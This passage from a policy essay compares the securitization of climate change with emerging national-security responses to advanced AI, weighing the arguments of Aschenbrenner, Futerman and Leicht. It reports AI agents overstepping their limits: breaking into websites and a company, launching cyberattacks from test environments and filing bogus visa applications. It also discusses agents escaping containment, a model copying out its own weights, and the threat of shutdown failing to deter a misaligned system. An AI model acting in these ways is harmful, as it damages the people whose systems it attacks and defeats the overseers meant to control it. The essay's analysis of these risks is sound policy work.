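The two June 2026 directives are a small test of that idea, with mixed results. Both refer to adversaries, as the party explanation predicts, but neither names China or contains the word "catastrophic" or "existential". Apart from the secrecy, they rely on ordinary administrative measures: voluntary agreements, new hiring, and deadlines for reports. The order expressly rules out requiring the kind of permit that drug companies need before they can sell a medicine. By the Copenhagen School's standard this is hardly securitization, because the government claimed no exceptional power over the companies and even declined some fairly normal ones.

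Two other papers argue that security talk weakens protection. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, starts from nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian reactors, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower target for designers. He thought experts should measure risks and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no such agreed limit, and that companies and "AI safety" groups have set their own standards instead. They think talk of an arms race and of extinction speeds AI into military use below the standard that other defense equipment has to meet.

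The June order partly supports their argument, since an intelligence chief decides in secret which models deserve attention. But his threshold only determines which companies are invited to share a model, not how much risk is acceptable. The argument is also stronger about the arms race than about extinction. Most people who warn of extinction want development to slow down, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found talk of catastrophe and talk of armies in different places. Aschenbrenner, who combines the two, is the sort of writer Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind.

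In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks the belief is wrong even if winning is the only goal, because no lead lasts. According to Stanford's AI Index, the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. That figure is a poor guide to military strength because it is based on a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Abiri's claim that politicians use the race to argue against rules is easier to document. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, describing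 the country as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy.

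## What the climate record predicts for AI

The table below turns the main climate findings into predictions about AI, each with a result that would show it to be wrong, since a comparison that fits any outcome is worth little. Most of the tests concern the United States, because most of the leading developers and new agencies are there.

For AI, mitigation means reducing the chance that developers build systems with the wrong goals or lose the ability to stop them. Adaptation means making banks, hospitals and power grids harder to attack, whether the attackers are people or AI systems.

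| What happened with climate change | Prediction for AI | Sign so far | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense ministries described floods and conflict and mostly left out emissions | Security agencies stress foreign states and criminals and leave out their own side's development of AI | Mixed | The Super Intelligence Force's report, due in February 2027, recommends binding rules for American developers because of how their models behave |
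| Ministries did the parts of the problem within their remit, such as disaster relief | Security agencies protect networks and prosecute hackers, and leave the training of models alone | Mostly fits | An agency holds up a model because of what it does unasked, not because of what users could do with it |
| Governments treated military emissions leniently | Governments exempt their own AI projects | Partly fits | A law applies the same safety rules and outside checks to military and civilian systems |
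| The Security Council never ordered emissions cuts | Rivalry prevents a global body with power over AI developers | Fits | The United States and China both accept inspections or a common limit |
| A new American government dropped the framing | A new government drops AI catastrophe from its security policy | One partial case | The next president from another party keeps the main measures |
| The framing helped where the security measure also cut emissions, as with Russian gas | It helps with AI where the measure also makes loss of control less likely, as containing agents or outside testing might | Too early | Labs adopt such measures by 2028, and agents escape as often as before |

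### The signs so far

Jay Clayton, who runs the Super Intelligence Force, provided evidence for and against the first prediction within two days. On 16 October, the day after the Force first met, he told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had significant technical ability and that America had to stay ahead of them (Frudd 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). Prosecutors had just charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. Clayton said the case showed why winning the AI race was "a national security prerogative", although Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that he did not say a foreign state was behind it.

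The Justice Department's task force fits the prediction too. According to the law firm Bracewell's summary, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's founding memo directs it to protect American leadership in AI and to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". But the memo's targets include companies engaged in "other unlawful conduct", which a bold prosecutor might stretch to cover a developer whose agents break into a website.

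On 17 October Clayton sounded quite different, telling developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He said the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar warning to the labs. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (RedState, 2026) says the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

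Most defense papers on climate change never discussed its cause, so this is already better than predicted. Making developers pay for what their agents do would also be a form of mitigation, since it makes careless development more expensive. The first prediction could well prove wrong in February.

The second is doing better. The Force's committees cover incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, which is work that intelligence officials, civil defense planners and prosecutors already do. Officials have intervened over a model's release at least once. *Locked Down*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how Anthropic had to negotiate at length before the administration accepted the release of its model Fable 5. But Anthropic won officials over by showing that its filters would refuse dangerous requests, so the argument was about misuse.

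Evidence on exemptions is thinner. The EU's AI Act leaves out military systems, and the June memorandum asks American agencies to buy only AI they can control but lets them judge that for themselves. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes an Air Force command that will log every use of AI in a registry and follow the Pentagon's own 2021 guidance. That is closer to self-regulation than to a full exemption. Government projects can go wrong as private ones do. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the test environments of Britain's AI Security Institute.

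The United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no rules. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists sensible aims for it: avoiding misunderstandings, sharing test methods, keeping people in control and warning each other of serious incidents. But two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. The climate record still gives some reason for hope, because the 2014 announcement by Obama and Xi did more for the Paris Agreement than the Security Council did.

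AI policy has also changed with the presidency. Trump replaced Biden's order on AI testing with a narrower, voluntary one. Because the Super Intelligence Force rests on a presidential decision, the next president can abolish it as easily as Trump dropped climate security. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the Force lacks authorization from Congress.

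### Where security measures and safety overlap

The last row of the table matters most to anyone hoping the security argument will help. In Europe after 2022, wind farms both replaced Russian gas and cut emissions. For AI, the closest equivalent may be protecting a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Suppose the file is one terabyte and the lab limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding it to one megabyte a second. A spy, or the model itself, would then need about 12 days to copy it out, which would give staff time to notice.

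Other security measures overlap less with AI safety. Vetting employees stops spies but does nothing to make a model safer. Heavy secrecy can reduce safety by denying outside testers the access they need.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech report from early December, says that the companies in the White House accord promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and want the independent committee overseeing compliance to meet by 31 January 2027.

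Australia's review of AI security, which followed the intrusion into one of its government portals, went further. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* lists proposals for immediate reporting of misaligned behavior, independent evaluation of models, and a possible offense of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. None of these proposals is law yet. The article also says the government wants companies to build data centers in Australia for training the most advanced models, so that a conflict abroad cannot cut off its access. Europe similarly built gas terminals alongside its solar panels to secure its energy supply.

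### Where AI differs from climate change

Cutting emissions means changing what billions of people burn, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced AI. A government could restrict those companies without raising most voters' bills, and many climate measures failed because they increased those bills.

On the other hand, a disaster takes only one developer losing control of a system. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of six developers independently has a 2% chance a year of a disaster. The chance of at least one is then about 11%. If five of them cut their risk to 0.2% and the sixth does nothing, the chance falls to about 3%, and the holdout accounts for two thirds of what remains. If the holdout speeds up because the others have slowed and its own risk rises to 5%, the total is about 6%. So one reckless company can undo part of the benefit, but partial cooperation still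 reduces the risk. The number of developers may not stay small. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, and Leicht points out that users can train the safeguards out.

Harm from AI can also strike the developer's own country first, whereas most of the damage from a tonne of American carbon dioxide falls on other countries and on people not yet born. OpenAI's agents entered American government websites, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August 2026 (MeriTalk). A government has a selfish reason to prevent such incidents, which it mostly lacks with carbon. But if it worries only about intrusions into its own websites, it may settle for better passwords and firewalls.

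The source of the harm is also easier to identify with AI than with climate change. Scientists can calculate that warming made a flood more likely, but no court can attribute the flood to one power station. With AI, officials could tell Anthropic to help the State Department patch its system. Identifying the source depends on companies keeping and sharing records, and would be much harder if a stranger were running a published model at home.

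The security response to AI has been faster than the response to climate change, which both helps and hurts. The Security Council first debated climate change 19 years after the scientists' warning of 1988, while the Super Intelligence Force came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. But legislators also have less time to write a good law, and engineers may have less time to correct a bad one, whereas governments usually got another chance with climate change.

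The difference that should worry advocates most is that states want AI itself, whereas carbon dioxide is a by-product of the energy they want. Once solar panels became cheap, governments could often have the energy without the emissions. But an army that wants AI to break into enemy computers wants the same ability that makes an escaped system dangerous. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's head promised "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's programs continue as before, so the new name proves little by itself.

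The closest AI equivalent of a solar panel would be a system as capable as any rival's that reliably did what its operators intended. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. If the climate record is a guide, research on this problem before the next crisis will matter more than speeches made during it.

These differences make AI look more like terrorism than like warming, and governments could well react faster and more harshly to the next AI attack than they have to heatwaves. They are less certain to choose the right target, since one response to the September 11 attacks was to invade Iraq.

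### Aschenbrenner's national program

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known argument for putting the national security state in charge of AI. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some kind of government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He does not expect literal nationalization. The labs might work for the government as Boeing does, or merge more or less voluntarily, while a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

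One of his reasons is that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, which he thinks only institutions with centuries of checks behind them can be trusted with. Another is that he thinks no private company could protect its weights against an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's work on how to secure such a program, calls all the leading American labs "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party, but also warns that securing a national project wouldn't be easy.

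Misalignment is also part of Aschenbrenner's argument. He expects competing labs to rush when they should slow down, and regulation to be too slow for a crisis that changes every week. In his view, a government that had won the race could use its lead to solve safety problems, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted limits, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

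He imagines officials considering a three-month delay to a training run because the alignment tests look ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks this shows the need for a serious chain of command, but it also shows that anyone in that chain would be under pressure to carry on. Estonia's defense ministry agreed to consider climate goals only where they did not conflict with defense, and a project meant to beat China would probably treat alignment tests the same way.

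Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, use the term "response risk" for cases like this, where the reaction to a danger creates a new one. Their climate example is using particles to cool the planet, which a war could suddenly interrupt. They also warn more generally that emergency powers can shield leaders from scrutiny. A government that monopolized superintelligence would be an extreme case. Aschenbrenner is not confident that the government would be competent, but he thinks startups would be worse.

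He says his main claim is a forecast, so it can be checked. He expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps including AI that hacks critical systems on its own, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Something close to that happened in July 2026. The response so far has been a voluntary accord and a task force, which is far short of his project, but his forecast runs until 2028.

### Futerman's reply

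Gideon Futerman, who works on extreme risks, replied in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to predict. Futerman relied on Sears's argument that efforts to protect humanity fail when the great powers treat one another as the threat. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity".

Futerman's best point is that officials who believe their country's survival depends on winning are unlikely to notice that they have won, and so are unlikely to use their lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner wants. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Futerman preferred to treat AI as a threat to humanity, which could lead to a moratorium, and thought ordinary regulation was a safer fallback than a national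 race. He also noted that no country would have to give up superintelligence, because nobody has it yet, whereas in 1946 the United States would have had to give up the bomb.

Some of this is weaker than it looks. Word counts show what an author emphasizes, not what a government would do. Sears defines failure partly as a response too small to remove the danger, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. When readers challenged Futerman on this point, he accepted that he had worded it badly. He also suggested that a pause might be fairly easy because superintelligence would be so expensive that only a large government effort could pay for it. That looks less likely now that private investors have paid for models that can break into other companies.

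The climate record gives him mixed support. The argument that warming threatens everyone attracted 113 sponsors at the UN but didn't produce a resolution, so his preferred framing did badly. Calling climate change a national threat mostly had little effect, but it didn't lead countries to burn more coal.

Energy security is a closer parallel to an AI race. When South Africa's oil supply was threatened, its patriotic response was to make petrol from coal, which added to carbon emissions. If the patriotic response to China is to train bigger models faster, the national framing similarly adds to the risk of AI catastrophe, and Futerman's warning holds.

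### Leicht's change of mind

In March 2025 Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* against treating the arrival of the security state as inevitable. Military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defense budget. Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Private money was already paying for AI progress, and Trump's allies in the technology industry disliked government control.

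Leicht suspected that some people who predicted a takeover stood to gain from it. Established labs could use government ties to keep out new competitors, defense firms could expect contracts, and safety advocates hoped Republicans would accept a security argument for rules they would otherwise reject. Once enough people believe the prediction, they write their proposals to match it, and it starts to come true. Climate advocates had a similar hope when they looked for generals to persuade conservatives.

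He worried that secrecy would shut out experts and voters, that the change would be irreversible, that conflict would become more likely, that America would lose the competition that had put it ahead, and that racing militaries would cut corners on safety. The climate record contradicts the worry about irreversibility, at least as a general rule, since the Pentagon dropped climate security as soon as a new president wanted it to. But climate security never involved much money. France's reactors and South Africa's coal plants lasted because governments had spent heavily on them, and large military AI contracts would be more like those.

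After the summer of 2026, Leicht decided that government control was coming after all, because the risks had become real and officials would not accept the companies' assurances. Labs can promise only that theft or misuse is unlikely, which doesn't satisfy intelligence officers. He also thinks control could last, because AI depends on a few data centers and chip suppliers that governments can watch, perhaps with AI's help. In *Locked Down* he therefore asks how to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and independent bodies.

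OpenAI's agents attacked a company and people of many opinions noticed, which explains his new view more simply than the idea that the prophecy fulfilled itself. His advice about Congress fits the climate record well, because laws outlasted strategies. The Super Intelligence Force has so far followed only part of his advice. Its vice chairs include a civilian regulator, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, as well as a Pentagon official, but an intelligence chief runs it and Congress has no formal role.

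### Critics who doubt the danger

If AI catastrophe is unlikely, agencies are right to concentrate on hackers and hostile states. Writers at the Breakthrough Journal, who have argued for years against apocalyptic environmentalism, take roughly this position. They accept that AI could do terrible damage, but mainly as a tool that people use. They think safety advocates talk too much about extinction and too little about plausible catastrophes.

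They call the concept of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that helps someone make a bioweapon and to one that ignores its instructions. Separating misuse from misalignment removes most of that problem, but it does not settle whose intentions should count when a developer and a user disagree.

Their better objection is that every prominent incident came from models in tests, in OpenAI's case with the usual safeguards switched off, and that released products have shown no clear sign of dangerous misalignment. This is a good reason not to treat the Hugging Face attack as typical of the chatbots people use. But the company that was attacked was not part of the test. Labs also run their most capable models internally before releasing them, so an early failure would most likely happen inside a lab.

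Other sceptics put resilience first, which is more attractive for AI than adaptation was for the climate. A sea wall protects one base, while a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it from both human hackers and rogue AI agents. Governments don't reliably pay for resilience, though. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing adequately for pandemics would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year, and most did not spend it even after Covid-19.

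People who fear superintelligence also have reason to want resilience, as long as it doesn't use up the time and authority needed to restrain development. Advocates of mitigation said the same about sea walls, and most governments ended up with too little mitigation and too few sea walls.

### The atomic bomb as a precedent

Climate change may be the wrong comparison. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, looks instead at why the world acquired nuclear weapons and then kept them. The author's forum post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, explains the argument and suggests that it may apply to AI.

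When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. Leading scientists wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people agreed on the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone understands what it will do. The political scientist Florian Rabitz similarly concludes that uncertainty makes cooperation on technology treaties hardest at the start, and that by the time it eases, the technology has become entrenched.

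Many people believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, the risk is about 4% over a four-year presidential term and 63% over a century. Each government therefore has a reason to keep the weapons, though later generations bear most of the danger.

The author doubts the common view that AI, unlike climate change, will stop being a danger once someone learns to build it safely, because alignment may be a long, messy process and a solution might not last. In that case, each new model could look like a reasonable gamble to the company or government building it.

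Nuclear weapons are a closer analogy to AI than climate change is in one respect, because governments wanted them for their power. But unlike AI systems, bombs do not act on their own. In the newsletter Hegemon, a political scientist who served on Sears's dissertation committee points out that deterrence works because each state has cities to lose. A misaligned AI system has none, and the threat of shutdown may not deter it if copies exist elsewhere.

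He suggests civil–military relations as a better model. A ruler needs a strong army but fears a coup, so he may promote loyal officers over able ones and split up the command, which weakens the army in war. Sandboxes and restrictions on AI agents similarly give up some ability for control. This model suggests a more hopeful prediction than the climate record does. Many rulers with dangerous neighbors have accepted weaker armies because they feared their own generals more. Governments might accept weaker AI if they came to fear it as much.

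Nuclear history also suggests that a scare can lead to agreements without stopping an arms buildup. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The world's stock of warheads then roughly doubled before it peaked in the 1980s. The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline, and it does not limit AI.

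### How much one precedent can support

A reader might start with a 50% estimate that security arguments will bring real limits on AI development. She might expect a 90% chance of a climate record this poor if those arguments are going to fail for AI, and still a 60% chance if they are going to work, because AI differs so much from carbon. By this rough calculation, the climate record should lower her estimate that they will work to 40%.

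A reader who thinks the two problems are very alike might put the second figure at 20% and end up at 18%. One who thinks the climate record would look the same either way should stay at 50%. These readers disagree mostly about how alike the problems are, so more climate case studies would not settle it.

The climate record also contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. American, British and EU officials borrowed the threat-multiplier argument from one another, so ten documents using the phrase are closer to one observation than to ten. The same few powers dominated the Security Council throughout.

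Predictions that also hold outside climate policy deserve more trust. One is that governments will seek exemptions for their own projects. The Pentagon sought one at Kyoto, the EU wrote one into its AI law, the 1963 test ban treaty still allowed underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their bombs. The evidence that a new government will drop the security framing comes almost entirely from the United States, and nuclear policy is a counterexample, since American presidents of both parties kept deterrence for eighty years.
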